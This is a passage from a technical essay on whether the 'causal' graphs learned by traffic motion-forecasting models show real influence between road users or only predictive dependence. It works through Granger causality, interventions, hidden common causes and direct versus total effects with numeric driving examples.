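# Causal influence and predictive dependence in the graphs that driving models learn

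## Predicting traffic and the question of who influences whom

Motion forecasting means estimating where road users will be a few seconds from now, and an automated vehicle depends on it to choose a safe path. Some forecasting models also produce a graph of each scene, with an arrow from road user A to road user B where A appears to affect B. Their designers often call this graph causal. The word can mean that A's movements help to forecast B's. It can also mean that B would have moved differently if A had, which is a much stronger claim and harder to test.

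*Curb Your Attention* (Ahmadi, Mercurius and colleagues, 2024) describes a case where the difference matters. Car Y follows car R towards a junction, and their paths are almost the same until Y turns left there. A model that relied on this similarity would forecast Y's path well on the approach, but at the junction it would predict that Y keeps following R. An automated vehicle, B, that planned around this prediction could collide with Y. R probably affected Y's speed, since drivers brake when the car ahead brakes, but it didn't affect where Y's driver wanted to go. Ahmadi and colleagues built CRiTIC, a model that learns a graph of influence between road users, to avoid such errors.

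### The forecasting task

Researchers call any road user in a scene an agent, whether car, cyclist or pedestrian, and the one whose future path they want to predict is the target agent. Wang, Lavoie and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy*, write the task as

$$p(\hat{s}_{t+1,\,t+T_f}) = f(o_{t-T_h,\,t})$$

A traffic prediction model $f$ takes the observations $o$ from the last $T_h$ seconds and returns a probability distribution over the states $\hat{s}$ in the next $T_f$ seconds. The observations usually include each agent's position, heading, speed and size, along with a map of the lanes and crossings. In a driving system, prediction comes after perception, which turns sensor readings into tracked objects, and before planning, which picks the vehicle's own path.

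The same second of motion can come before a turn, a stop or a straight run, so models return several candidate paths. The Waymo benchmark asks for six, with a likelihood for each, as *MotionLM* (2023) explains. A common score is minADE, the minimum average displacement error. With $s_t$ as the true position at time step $t$ and $\hat{s}_t^{\,k}$ as the position on candidate path $k$,

$$\text{minADE} = \min_{k}\ \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert s_t - \hat{s}_t^{\,k}\rVert_2$$

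The score is the average distance in metres between the true path and the closest candidate. Suppose five candidates go straight, the sixth turns left, and the car turns left. If the sixth path is half a metre from the true path on average, the score is 0.5, however far off the other five were and however low a probability the model assigned to the turn. Strong models score around 0.6 on the Waymo validation data. The score is computed only from the predicted and true paths, so it doesn't show which agents the model used to make its predictions.

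Two datasets recur in this work. *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) introduced the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which holds more than 100,000 twenty-second segments that Waymo's vehicles recorded in six US cities. In the standard task, these are cut into 9.1-second scenes, and the model predicts the last eight seconds of each scene from the first 1.1. *INTERACTION Dataset* (Zhan, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduced INTERACTION, a set of drone and traffic-camera recordings of roundabouts, merges and intersections in several countries. Ahmadi and colleagues use it to predict three seconds of motion from one second.

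A camera's position affects which causes of a driver's behavior it can record. Zhan and colleagues chose a view from above partly because sensors on a vehicle miss agents hidden behind other objects. A recording made from a vehicle can therefore show a driver reacting to somebody who isn't in the data.

Scenes are crowded, too. In the Waymo data 46% of them contain more than 32 agents, which makes over a thousand ordered pairs in which one agent might affect another. Many models handle this with attention, a mechanism that lets the model draw on different agents to different degrees. The model encodes each agent as a vector and computes three further vectors from it: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the target agent's query with every agent's key to get a score for each, rescales the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and takes the average of the values using those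 weights. In matrix form, with $d_k$ as the length of a key,

$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Training adjusts the parameters that produce these attention weights to reduce prediction error on recorded scenes. An agent can get a large weight because the target's driver was watching it, or merely because it tended to move in step with the target. The table of weights may therefore not show who influences whom, although it looks a lot like a graph that does. In *Super Agents and Confounders*, Jost, Paparusso and colleagues (2026) caution against using it even to explain the model, citing earlier work showing that attention weights often fail to match other measures of which inputs matter.

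### Causal graphs and interventions

Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, count three major formal languages for causal claims. The two that appear most in this subject are directed graphs and structural equations. This account follows the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018).

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from X to Y where X is a direct cause of Y. Roughly, this means that changing X can change Y even with every other variable in the graph held fixed. In one of the Waymo scenes, a car waits for a pedestrian to clear the crossing before it turns, so a causal graph of that scene would have an arrow from the pedestrian's position to the car's speed. Sometimes two drivers influence each other, as when both inch forward at an all-way stop. Giving each driver a separate variable for each moment keeps the arrows from forming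 a loop, because one driver's position now can affect the other's position only at later moments.

A structural causal model adds an equation for each variable that has causes in the model. Take a pedestrian and two cars, where car B drives behind car A. Let $P = 1$ if the pedestrian is on the crossing, $A = 1$ if car A brakes and $B = 1$ if car B brakes. A very simple model is

$$A = P, \qquad B = A$$

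An intervention overrides one equation and leaves the others unchanged. $do(A = 1)$ means that something from outside makes car A brake, such as a passenger pulling the handbrake while the crossing is empty. Car B then brakes as well, because its equation still holds. No pedestrian appears, because braking does not cause pedestrians to cross. $do(B = 1)$ changes neither A nor P.

In this example, car A is a mediator because the pedestrian influences car B only through it. Whether an influence counts as direct depends on which variables the model includes. If the data had no record of car A, the right graph would have an arrow from the pedestrian to car B. Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) encountered this problem in *Causal Agents* when they asked people to label the agents that affect a vehicle's driving. If the vehicle is behind a queue of five cars and the front car brakes, each one behind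 it may brake in turn, but the researchers expected labellers to mark only the car directly ahead of the vehicle.

A hidden common cause is an unrecorded factor that moves two agents at once. Suppose cars A and B drive in neighbouring lanes and both drivers can see debris on the road, while the recording vehicle cannot. Let $U = 1$ when there is debris, and let $A = U$ and $B = U$. Neither car affects the other. If debris turns up on 10% of occasions, then

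$$\Pr(B = 1 \mid A = 1) = 1, \qquad \Pr(B = 1 \mid do(A = 1)) = 0.1$$

In the recordings, car B brakes whenever car A does, so the probability that B brakes given that A brakes is 1. If someone made A brake, B would brake only when there was debris, which has a probability of 0.1. *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof that B's braking probability differs between these two cases in this model whenever the probability of debris, the hidden cause, is strictly between 0 and 1. Even with a million recordings, the observed probability would still be 1. If A's driver reacts half a second sooner than B's, A's past helps to forecast B. Granger causality, the predictive standard behind many learned driving graphs, picks out this pattern.

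### Three questions behind the word "causal"

When someone calls the link from agent A to agent B causal, they might be answering any of these questions:

- Does the model use A when it predicts B?
- Does A's past help to predict B?
- Would B behave differently if A did?

Researchers can settle whether the model uses A by experiment, because they can change the model's input or internals and run it again. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports tests of this kind on three driving models. The experimenters altered each model's internal prediction of a surrounding vehicle and checked whether the planned path changed. It changed in 36 of 59 cases for one model, 37 of 58 for another and 40 of 64 for the third. The paper concludes that these predictions causally affect planning. "Causally" is a fair word here, but the effect is inside the model and isn't evidence of how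 a human driver would react.

A model can also use agents that the driver apparently ignored. Roelofs and colleagues show a Waymo scene in which the recording vehicle turned right. When they deleted the agents that their labellers had judged irrelevant to the vehicle's driving, the forecasting model Scene Transformer no longer included the turn among its predictions.

A forecasting model can use a surrounding agent without benefiting from it. Jost and colleagues measured how much each surrounding agent helped or hurt the accuracy of one such model, QEANet, on the nuScenes dataset. The model's minADE over ten candidate paths was 1.053 metres with all agents in the input, 1.116 with no surrounding agents, and 0.961 with only the helpful ones. So the model was using many agents that made its forecasts worse. The 0.961 is somewhat optimistic, because identifying the helpful agents required knowing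 the true future, and some of them may have helped by luck. It seems more telling that when Jost and colleagues trained the same model five times from different random starting points, the five versions agreed on which agents were helpful about as often as chance would produce. A single trained model therefore looks like a noisy instrument for measuring predictive dependence, the property of traffic that A's past helps to forecast B for whatever reason.

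Causal influence is a fact about the road users, namely that an intervention on A would change what B does. The debris example has predictive dependence without causal influence, but there can also be causal influence without predictive dependence. If the car ahead on a quiet motorway holds exactly the same speed throughout a recording, its past adds nothing to a forecast of the car behind, even though the car behind would slow down if the car ahead braked. Some recent work on driving addresses causal influence explicitly. *CausalDriveBench* (2026), a test for models that combine vision, language and driving, separates entities that cause the vehicle's current behaviour from ones that are prominent but do not affect it, and includes questions about what would happen under an intervention.

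### Why a vehicle choosing its own action needs the causal answer

Predictive dependence could be enough for a roadside camera that only counts and forecasts passing cars. But an automated vehicle is one of the agents in the scene, and it has to choose what to do. In *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction*, Tolstaya, Mahjourian and colleagues (2021) phrase the question for the vehicle as "If I take action X, what will agent B do?", which is a question about an intervention.

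Tolstaya and colleagues trained a model that receives one agent's future path as an extra input and predicts the paths of the other agents. During training, this input is the path the agent actually took. Adding it cut the average error, weighted by the probability of each candidate path, from 3.486 to 3.142 metres. They then scored the interaction between two agents by how much knowing A's future shifts the prediction for B, averaged over A's possible futures. That average is the mutual information between the two futures, which is symmetric, so $I(A, B) = I(B, A)$. When one car closely follows another, the score is therefore the same in both directions, although it is mostly the driver behind who reacts. The score can be used to find pairs of agents worth attention, but not to determine the direction of influence between them.

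*Chatting about Conditional Trajectory Prediction* (2026) still takes this approach, using the vehicle's own motion plan to predict how surrounding agents will move. According to *INTERACT* (2026), however, most existing forecasters leave out the vehicle's intended future.

Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2022), in *Interventional Behavior Prediction*, argue that planning with a conditional model is dangerous. They simulated a human-driven car and a robot car, both 15 metres from the point where their paths cross. The human drives at 8 metres per second and the robot at 5, so the human would normally get there first and the robot would give way, but the robot accelerates hard. According to the conditional distribution, the human always yields and the cars never collide. When they ran the manoeuvre in simulation, the human sometimes did not yield, and at other times yielded but started braking much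 later than predicted.

The error arises because conditioning treats the robot's path as evidence about the other driver. In the data the conditional distribution describes, both cars respond to each other, and a car in the robot's position mostly speeds up when the other driver has already begun to slow. Seeing it speed up is good evidence that the other driver is yielding. A planner's own decision to speed up provides no such evidence, because nothing the other driver did caused it. In the notation of the debris example, the vehicle needs $\Pr(B \mid do(A))$, but the model supplies $\Pr(B \mid A)$.

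Ordinary accuracy tests make this worse. Tang and colleagues examined Trajectron++, a forecasting model that takes the vehicle's future path as input, and found that later parts of that path were affecting its predictions for earlier moments, as if other drivers could see the vehicle's plan in advance. After they blocked the channel responsible, the negative log-likelihood of the true path rose from 1.61 to 1.77 (lower is better), so a benchmark using that measure would have ranked the faulty version higher. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the repair is only partial. It also would not address a hidden common cause such as the debris, which affects both cars before either moves. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) traces the difficulty to the data, which include the outcomes of the actions drivers took but not the responses to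 actions they didn't take. Any claim about those missing responses has to rest on causal assumptions, which Ma and colleagues want researchers to state and, where possible, support with experiments or interactive simulation.

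## Granger causality and the effects of intervention

Designers of driving graphs mostly take their causal assumptions from Granger causality, an idea from economics that defines a cause as something that helps forecast its effect. Under certain conditions, the arrows in a Granger-causal graph match the effects of interventions. Traffic meets some of these conditions fairly well and others badly.

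### Defining a cause by its use in forecasting

Granger (1969), in *Investigating Causal Relations by Econometric Models and Cross-spectral Methods*, began from the assumption that the future cannot cause the past. Suppose someone forecasts the next value of a series Y from all the information in the universe up to now. They then make another forecast from the same information minus the history of a series X. If leaving out X makes the forecast worse, X causes Y. With $U$ for all the information and $\sigma^2(Y \mid \cdot)$ for the variance of the error in the best possible forecast, the condition is

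$$\sigma^2(Y \mid U) < \sigma^2(Y \mid U - X)$$

Nobody can collect $U$, so Granger replaced it with a chosen set of recorded series. That made the definition testable, but it also made causality depend on which series were chosen. Granger warned that if the set omits a third series that drives both X and Y, X may appear to cause Y when it doesn't.

The smallest useful set contains only X and Y, which gives the pairwise form. In the linear version, an analyst fits two equations, one with Y's own past and one that adds X's:

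$$Y_t = \sum_{i=1}^{q} a_i Y_{t-i} + N_t$$

$$Y_t = \sum_{i=1}^{q} a'_i Y_{t-i} + \sum_{i=1}^{q} b_i X_{t-i} + \tilde{N}_t$$

Here $q$ is the number of past steps, and $N_t$ and $\tilde{N}_t$ are the forecast errors. X Granger-causes Y if $\tilde{N}_t$ has the smaller variance. X and Y could be the speeds of two cars, for example. An extra series almost always improves the fit a little on the data used for fitting, if only by chance. In *Advertising and Aggregate Consumption*, Ashley, Granger and Schmalensee (1980) therefore argued that tests should rely mainly on forecasts of data outside that sample. Using such a test, they could not show that advertising causes consumption, but they found some evidence that consumption causes advertising.

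Traffic scenes have many agents, and drivers don't respond linearly. Löwe, Madras and colleagues (2020), in *Amortized Causal Discovery*, use a definition that allows for both. Each of $N$ series has an update function $g_j$:

$$x_j^{t+1} = g_j(x_1^{\le t}, \dots, x_N^{\le t}) + \varepsilon_j^{t+1}$$

Here $x_i^{\le t}$ is everything recorded about agent $i$ up to time $t$, and $\varepsilon$ is independent noise. Agent $i$ Granger-causes agent $j$ if $g_j$ depends on $i$'s past, meaning that two possible pasts for $i$ give different values of $g_j$ while the pasts of all the other agents stay the same.

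The pairwise and multivariate forms can produce different graphs of the same traffic. Suppose car C follows car B, which follows car A, and each driver responds only to the car directly ahead, one step later. Let $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ be the cars' accelerations relative to their averages, in some convenient unit:

$$B_t = A_{t-1} + \varepsilon^B_t, \qquad C_t = B_{t-1} + \varepsilon^C_t$$

A's acceleration varies independently from step to step with variance 1, and each noise term has variance 0.25. Forecasting C from its own past alone gives an error variance of 1.5. Adding A's past reduces this to 0.5, so A Granger-causes C in the pairwise form. Adding B's past instead reduces it to 0.25, and adding A's past as well reduces it no further. The multivariate graph therefore has only two arrows, from A to B and from B to C. For a queue of six such cars, the pairwise graph has 15 arrows and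 the multivariate graph has 5. The pairwise arrow from A to C reflects a real effect, by way of B, but it doesn't show which car C's driver is responding to.

Neither form mentions intervention, so neither is a statement about $P(Y \mid do(X = x))$. Eichler and Didelez (2007), in *Causal Reasoning in Graphical Time Series Models*, define causal effects between time series by intervention instead. They measure the effect of X on Y after $h$ steps by

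$$E[\,Y_{t+h} \mid do(X_t = x)\,]$$

compared with Y's average when nobody intervenes. The multivariate Granger definition can look like the same thing, because it also changes one agent's past and holds the others fixed. But there the change is to an input of a forecasting function. In Eichler and Didelez's definition, the change is to the car.

### An arrow without an effect

Suppose cars X and Y drive in neighbouring lanes through roadworks, where a worker waves traffic on or slows it down. The cameras don't record the worker's signal, S. Driver X responds to it after one step and driver Y after two:

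$$X_t = S_{t-1} + \varepsilon^X_t, \qquad Y_t = S_{t-2} + \varepsilon^Y_t$$

S varies independently from step to step with variance 1, and each driver's noise has variance 0.25. Neither car appears in the other's equation, so neither affects the other.

Y's own past contains only older signals, which have no bearing on what Y does next, so the error variance is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. X's latest value is much more informative. $X_{t-1}$ equals $S_{t-2}$ plus some noise, and $S_{t-2}$ is precisely the signal to which Y is about to respond. The best estimate of that signal is $0.8\,X_{t-1}$, which leaves a variance of

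$$1 - \frac{1}{1 + 0.25} = 0.2$$

With Y's own noise added, the error variance is 0.45.

| Information available for forecasting Y | Error variance |
|---|---|
| Y's past | 1.25 |
| Y's past and X's past | 0.45 |
| Y's past and the signal's past | 0.25 |
| All three | 0.25 |

An observer who sees $X_{t-1} = 2$ should forecast 1.6 for $Y_t$. If someone takes over car X and sets $X_{t-1}$ to 2, the correct forecast for $Y_t$ is 0, its usual average, and the variance is still 1.25. Y's past doesn't help forecast X, so a graph learned from these two cars would have a single arrow from X to Y. The prices of butter and cheese can produce the same pattern. Both follow the price of milk, but cheese takes longer to make, so the price of butter appears to drive the price of cheese.

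Recording the signal S removes the arrow from X to Y, because X's past no longer improves the forecast. A forecaster who knows S has an error variance of 0.25, all of it from Y's own noise, which X's past cannot reduce.

Real signals usually last longer than one step, which makes the false arrows harder to recognise. If S still has a variance of 1 but a correlation of 0.9 between successive steps, adding X's past to the forecast of Y reduces the error variance from 0.551 to 0.377. Y's past now also helps to forecast X, because each car's past provides a second noisy reading of the signal, but it reduces the error variance only from 0.551 to 0.543. A graph with arrows in both directions would suggest that the two drivers react to each other.

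A hidden signal can even produce an arrow from a driver who never responds to it. In an example from Eichler and Didelez, put here in terms of traffic, car B follows car A and car C follows car B, while an unseen signal affects B after one step and C after two. Let each follower copy half of the acceleration ahead, let the signal act on B and C with a weight of 1, and let the signal and all the noise terms have equal variance. The best forecast of C from the recorded cars is then

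$$C_t \approx 1.0\,B_{t-1} - 0.25\,A_{t-2}$$

The true weights are 0.5 for B and 0 for A. If B speeds up after A did, B was probably just following A. If B speeds up and A did not, the signal is the more likely explanation, and C is about to respond to that signal too. So A's past helps to forecast C even when the forecast already uses B's past, and the multivariate graph has a false arrow from A to C.

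### An effect without an arrow

The opposite failure occurs when a cause doesn't vary. Suppose a following car moves halfway towards the speed of the car ahead at each step,

$$Y_t = 0.5\,Y_{t-1} + 0.5\,X_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

with a noise variance of 0.25, and suppose the lead car X drives at exactly 20 metres per second in every recording. The term $0.5\,X_{t-1}$ is then always 10, and the equation

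$$Y_t = 0.5\,Y_{t-1} + 10 + \varepsilon_t$$

fits the data just as well. The error variance is 0.25 with or without X, so X does not Granger-cause Y. If the lead car slowed to 10 metres per second, though, the follower's average speed would drop from 20 to 15 at the next step and to 12.5 at the one after, and would go on falling towards 10. An automated vehicle in the lead position that relied on the missing arrow would expect the car behind to keep coming at full speed.

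Granger recognized that, under his definition, a series that is exactly predictable from its own past cannot be a cause. He conceded that this might conflict with common sense in some cases, but he could find no testable alternative.

Lead cars rarely hold an exactly constant speed, but small variations in speed cause a similar problem. If the lead car's speed varies randomly from step to step with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres per second, leaving it out of the forecast raises the error variance from 0.25 to 0.26, a difference that could easily go undetected in a modest dataset. If the standard deviation is 2 metres per second, the error variance rises to 1.25, even though the follower reacts in exactly the same way. The improvement in a forecast is therefore a poor measure of how strongly one driver affects another, because it also depends on how much the influencing driver's behaviour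 varied. Emergency braking is rare in ordinary recordings, so some of the responses most important for safety contribute very little to average forecasting error.

Granger causality also misses influence when two drivers copy each other exactly. If $Y_t = X_{t-1}$ and $X_t = Y_{t-1}$, then $Y_t = Y_{t-2}$. We can therefore forecast Y from its own past without error, and adding X does not improve the forecast, although changing X would change Y at the next step.

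### When Granger arrows and causal arrows coincide

Theorists have proved that the two kinds of arrow agree if failures like these cannot happen. As Löwe and colleagues put it, Granger-causal relations are equivalent to relations in the underlying causal graph under two conditions: the data include all relevant variables, and no variable affects another within the same time step. The result concerns a summary graph, which has one node for each agent and an arrow from X to Y if X at some moment directly affects Y at a later one. In symbols, there is an arrow from X to Y exactly when, at some time $t$,

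$$Y_t \not\perp X_{<t} \mid Z_{<t}$$

where $Z$ stands for all the series other than X, including Y itself. In words, Y's present value still depends on X's past after one takes account of everybody else's past.

If every relevant series is recorded and no effect is instantaneous, a Granger arrow from X to Y implies a causal one. Suppose X has no causal arrow to Y. Then everything that directly affects $Y_t$ lies in the pasts of the other recorded series, including Y itself. The forecaster already has those pasts, so X's past cannot improve the forecast.

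The other half, that a causal arrow always shows up as a Granger arrow, usually rests on a further assumption called faithfulness. It means that series are independent only where the graph's structure makes them so, never by coincidence. The constant-speed leader and the two perfect imitators both violate it. Vowels, Camgoz and Bowden (2021), in *D'ya like DAGs?*, mention another violation, in which two paths of influence cancel out. Suppose A's braking makes C slow down directly, but also makes B leave the lane, which lets C speed up by the same amount. A pairwise test of A and C could then miss A's influence. A multivariate test would detect A's direct influence on C, because its forecast already includes B's past.

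Angelis, Quinzan and colleagues (2023), in *Double Machine Learning Based Structure Identification from Temporal Data*, prove an equivalence without assuming faithfulness. They require the target to be a function of earlier values of its causes, plus independent noise. The candidate cause still has to vary in the data, since no forecasting test could detect the influence of the constant-speed leader. Their theorem also allows candidate causes to share hidden causes. In traffic, two cars could both respond to an unrecorded light without spoiling the analysis of a third car, provided the third car's driver wasn't also responding to it, though at a junction that driver usually is.

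These theorems are about probability distributions, which in practice have to be estimated from finite data, and this adds errors. Angelis and colleagues tested their method on a benchmark of five gene networks, each with 100 genes and 46 recordings of 21 time steps. They scored each method by how often it ranked a true arrow above a false one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Their method scored between 0.54 and 0.70, and most of the methods they compared it with did worse. Gene networks are a hard case and differ from traffic in many ways, but a driving model also has to work from short recordings. The standard Waymo task provides only 1.1 seconds of history per scene.

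Eichler and Didelez describe a Granger arrow as only potentially causal, but they draw a stronger conclusion from a missing arrow. If the set of series is rich enough, the absence of an arrow from X to Y implies that an intervention on X has no effect on Y one step later. To rule out effects at every later step, there must be no route of arrows from X to Y. In the chain of three cars, there is no arrow from A to C, and forcing A to brake does not change C at the next step. It does change C at the step after that, through B.

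Driving models forecast several seconds ahead. C's acceleration two steps ahead is A's present acceleration plus noise. Knowing A's present acceleration reduces the error variance from 1.5 to 0.5, even for a forecaster who has all of B's past. A multivariate graph trained on long forecasts may therefore need an arrow from A to C that a graph trained on next-step forecasts would leave out.

Eichler and Didelez also require the decision to intervene to be independent of earlier events and of what other agents are doing at the same moment. The decision may affect the future only through the values of the series. A driver who brakes and sounds the horn breaks this second condition if the data contain speeds but no sounds, because others may react to the horn. *On Granger causality and the effect of interventions in time series* (2010) extends the analysis to several interventions in a row, which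 is closer to how a vehicle brakes. The paper assumes the true Granger graph is known, whereas a driving model has to learn it.

### Unrecorded signals, hazards and glances

The condition that traffic data most obviously fail is that all the relevant variables are included. Much of what the data omit is harmless because it affects only one car. A driver who is late for work may accelerate harder than usual, for example, but this only adds to the noise for that car. Omitted variables cause problems when they affect more than one agent.

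The Waymo motion data include the states of traffic lights, the most obvious common cause at a junction. Trajectory datasets usually leave out indicator and brake lights, hand signals, horns and where people are looking. A driver might slow and a pedestrian then step out because the two exchanged a glance, but a recording of positions shows only a car slowing and then a person walking. A driver looking at a phone doesn't react to the car ahead, so two scenes with the same positions and speeds can differ in whether one car influences the other.

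Debris and other hazards outside the cameras' view have the same effect as the roadworks signal. The condition seems easiest to satisfy in overhead recordings of cars following one another on a clear motorway. Drivers there respond mainly to the car ahead, so a Granger arrow from that car to its follower has a good chance of being causal. A busy junction recorded from one vehicle is probably close to the worst case. Some methods try to allow for hidden common causes, but they need further assumptions or more varied data.

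### Drivers who anticipate

Granger's approach relies on the order of events, but people in traffic often act on what they expect to happen. Suppose Y's driver signals a lane change. X's driver, further back in the other lane, sees the indicator and slows down, and a second later Y moves across. If the data doesn't record indicator lights, X appears to slow before Y does anything, so X's past improves the forecast of Y. The learned arrow would run from X to Y, although X slowed because Y's driver planned to change lanes.

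Y's intention came before both movements and led to them, so no effect preceded its cause. The intention is a common cause, like S in the roadworks example, except that it was in one of the drivers' heads. Recording the indicator would help for the same reason that recording S did. When a driver gives no outward sign and others guess the intention from experience, there is nothing comparable to record.

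Anticipation can also reverse the arrow between a leader and a follower. A lorry driver who can see over the car in front may notice a queue and brake before the car's driver does. The lorry's braking then helps to predict the car's braking, so the graph gains an arrow from the lorry to the car. Anyone who relied on that arrow would wrongly expect that making the lorry brake would slow the car in front.

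An arrow of this kind is sometimes correct. If Y's driver was waiting for a gap, Y changed lanes because X slowed, and would have stayed in its lane if X had closed the gap. A car that slows as a pedestrian nears a crossing may be responding to the pedestrian's evident intention to cross, giving the pedestrian a reason to step out, or quite possibly both. The recorded paths could be identical in all of these cases, so telling them apart would require knowing what Y or the pedestrian would have done if the car hadn't slowed.

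### Sampling, noise and short histories

Whether the condition about same-instant effects holds depends partly on how often the cameras record. Granger suggested that many apparently instantaneous effects in economics would disappear if people recorded the data more often. The Waymo motion data have ten positions a second, and drivers typically take about a second to react, so few real influences should fall within a single step. The nuScenes data have hand-labelled positions only twice a second, so more influences could fall within a single step.

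Slow sampling can also rearrange a graph. If we keep only every other step from the earlier chain of three cars, $B_t$ depends on $A_{t-1}$, which is now missing, so the arrow from A to B disappears. The arrow from B to C disappears for the same reason. But $C_t$ depends on $A_{t-2}$, which is still in the data, so the only arrow left runs from A to C. Real cars change speed more smoothly than this, so the remaining steps would contain some information about the missing ones, and the two true arrows would weaken instead of disappearing.

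Errors in the recorded positions have a similar effect. Suppose the cameras capture every step of the chain but measure B with an error variance of 0.25. The measured B is an imperfect record of what C's driver saw, and A's past helps to correct it. Adding A reduces the error variance for C from 0.458 to 0.375, so the multivariate form gains an arrow from A to C that would be absent with exact measurements. Anderson, Deistler and Dufour (2016) give general conditions under which added noise or filtering creates spurious Granger causality. They also show that noise that is small relative to the signal causes only small distortions. The distortion may therefore be negligible for a car close to the sensors, but it may be larger for one that is distant or half-hidden.

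The definitions use the whole past, but driving models receive only a small part of it. If a driver takes 1.5 seconds to respond to something, its cause falls outside the 1.1-second window of the Waymo task, so the model can miss a real influence. A short window also cuts off the target's own history. Another agent's past may then supply information that a longer record of the target would have contained, and the graph may include an arrow from that agent to the target for this reason alone.

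Löwe and colleagues also assume that the causal graph stays the same throughout each recording. Granger noted that causality may come and go when a series' statistical properties change over time, but he set that case aside because it led away from testable definitions. Causal influence commonly comes and goes in traffic. A pedestrian on a crossing influences a waiting car for a few seconds, then reaches the kerb and stops influencing it, often within a single nine-second scene.

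## What an arrow between two road users can mean

Causal influence means that an intervention on agent A would change what agent B does, but this definition doesn't specify which intervention. Suppose car B follows car A at 12 metres per second, which is also the speed B's driver would choose on an empty road. If A vanished, B would drive on as before. If A braked to a stop, B would brake too. If A's driver decided to turn off at the next junction and signalled, B's driver might move over before A changed speed. Whether A influences B therefore depends on whether the intervention removes A, changes its motion or changes its driver's plan.

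Epidemiologists have had a similar argument about obesity. According to *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*, Hernán and Taubman pointed out that exercise and liposuction may affect mortality differently even if both reduce body mass index, so a causal claim about obesity needs a specific intervention. The paper objects that this would stop epidemiologists from studying states such as obesity or high cholesterol as causes. Judea Pearl, who developed the do notation, objects for a different reason in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* He argues that a list of many factors would ideally describe obesity, and that their effect is well defined even if no one can measure them all. In traffic, this suggests describing A more fully, for example by recording whether A's driver sounds the horn while braking. Braking and vanishing would still be different interventions, so whoever draws the graph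 has to choose between them.

The effect of a changed plan also depends on who knows about it. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) distinguishes interventions that other agents learn of before they decide how to act from those that they don't. For example, a manufacturer might update its automated cars overnight so that they give way to anyone who merges. On the first morning, other drivers would react only to the cars' movements. A month later, many may cut in more boldly because they know that these cars always give way. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends the theory to changes that only some agents know about, such as an update that local taxi drivers have heard of but visitors haven't.

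### The removal effect

Deleting an agent gives the simplest measure of influence. Rahimi, Luan and colleagues (2023), in *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer*, define the causal effect of a set of agents $R$ as the average distance between the target agent's path with them and its path without them:

$$\mathcal{E}_R = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert y_t - y_t^{-R}\rVert_2$$

Here $y_t$ is the target's position at step $t$, and $y_t^{-R}$ is where it would have been if the agents in $R$ had been absent. Suppose a car would cover 10, 20 and 30 metres in the next one, two and three seconds on an empty road. A pedestrian on the crossing makes it stop, so it covers only 8, 12 and 12. The gaps are 2, 8 and 18 metres, and the removal effect is their average, 9.3 metres. Over the first second only, the effect would be 2 metres, so the result depends on the length of time measured. Because the effect is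 a distance, it also doesn't show whether the pedestrian made the car slow down or speed up.

Nobody can observe both paths on a real road, because the pedestrian is either there or not, and the same moment never recurs with the driver in the same state of attention. Staging the scene twice on a test track would only partly solve this, because the driver's path would vary a little between runs even if the pedestrian had no effect. Distances between paths are never negative, so averaging them over many pairs of runs would not cancel this error.

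An experimenter who added the pedestrian at random could still estimate the average path with and without one, but this would not measure the effect on each driver. If half of all drivers sped up for the pedestrian and half slowed down by the same amount, the two average paths would be the same even though every driver had reacted. A simulator can run the same scene twice, and Rahimi and colleagues use one to measure removal effects.

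### Direct and total effects

Removing an agent can also change what the others do, and their reactions may in turn affect the target. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, defines the total effect of X on Y as the result of setting X and letting everything else respond. For the direct effect, one sets X and holds all the other variables fixed. Take three cars in a queue, with C behind B and B behind A, and measure each car's acceleration relative to its average:

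$$B_t = 0.8\,A_{t-1} + \varepsilon^B_t, \qquad C_t = 0.5\,B_{t-1} + \varepsilon^C_t$$

If someone makes A brake harder by 1 metre per second squared, B brakes harder by 0.8 one step later and C by 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 a step after that, so the total effect of A on C is 0.4. If a second intervention holds B's acceleration fixed, C doesn't react, so the direct effect is zero. In the philosopher James Woodward's terms, which *Cognitive Neuroscience and Causal Inference* quotes, A is a contributing cause of C's braking but not a direct cause, relative to a set of variables that includes B.

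The removal effect is a total effect, whereas a multivariate Granger arrow, when it is causal, corresponds more closely to a direct effect. The two can therefore differ for A and C and both be correct. Rahimi and colleagues criticise human causal labels for overlooking indirect effects such as the one between A and C.

An automated vehicle in A's position needs the total effect, because it has to know what C will do whether the influence is direct or passes through other cars. Direct effects, however, are more likely to carry over to other scenes. Pearl illustrates this with a contraceptive pill suspected of causing thrombosis. The pill also prevents pregnancies, which promote thrombosis, so its total effect varies with how likely the women taking it are to become pregnant, while its direct effect stays the same. Similarly, C's reaction to the car immediately ahead is probably much the same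 on another street, but A's total effect on C depends on which cars are between them.

In a linear model like the queue, the direct effect doesn't depend on the values at which one holds the other variables. Drivers' reactions are rarely so simple. Suppose B blocks C's view of A, and B would leave the lane if A braked hard. C's driver brakes only on seeing A brake:

| Car A | Car B | C's braking (m/s²) |
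|---|---|---|
| Steady | In lane | 0 |
| Steady | Out of lane | 0 |
| Brakes | In lane | 0 |
| Brakes | Out of lane | 3 |

The total effect of A's braking is 3, because B leaves the lane and C then sees A. The direct effect is 0 if B is held in the lane and 3 if B is held out of it. Pearl calls these controlled direct effects. His natural direct effect is 0, because it holds B where it would have been if A had not braked, which is in the lane. The natural indirect effect, found by keeping A steady while B moves as if A had braked, is also 0. In a linear model the direct and indirect effects add up to the total, but here they do not, because C brakes only if A brakes and B leaves the lane.

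Under Pearl's definition, A has a controlled direct effect on C if changing A would change C for at least one setting of the other variables. The graph should therefore have an arrow from A to C, even though C's driver wouldn't react to A as long as B stayed in the lane.

### Agents that matter only together

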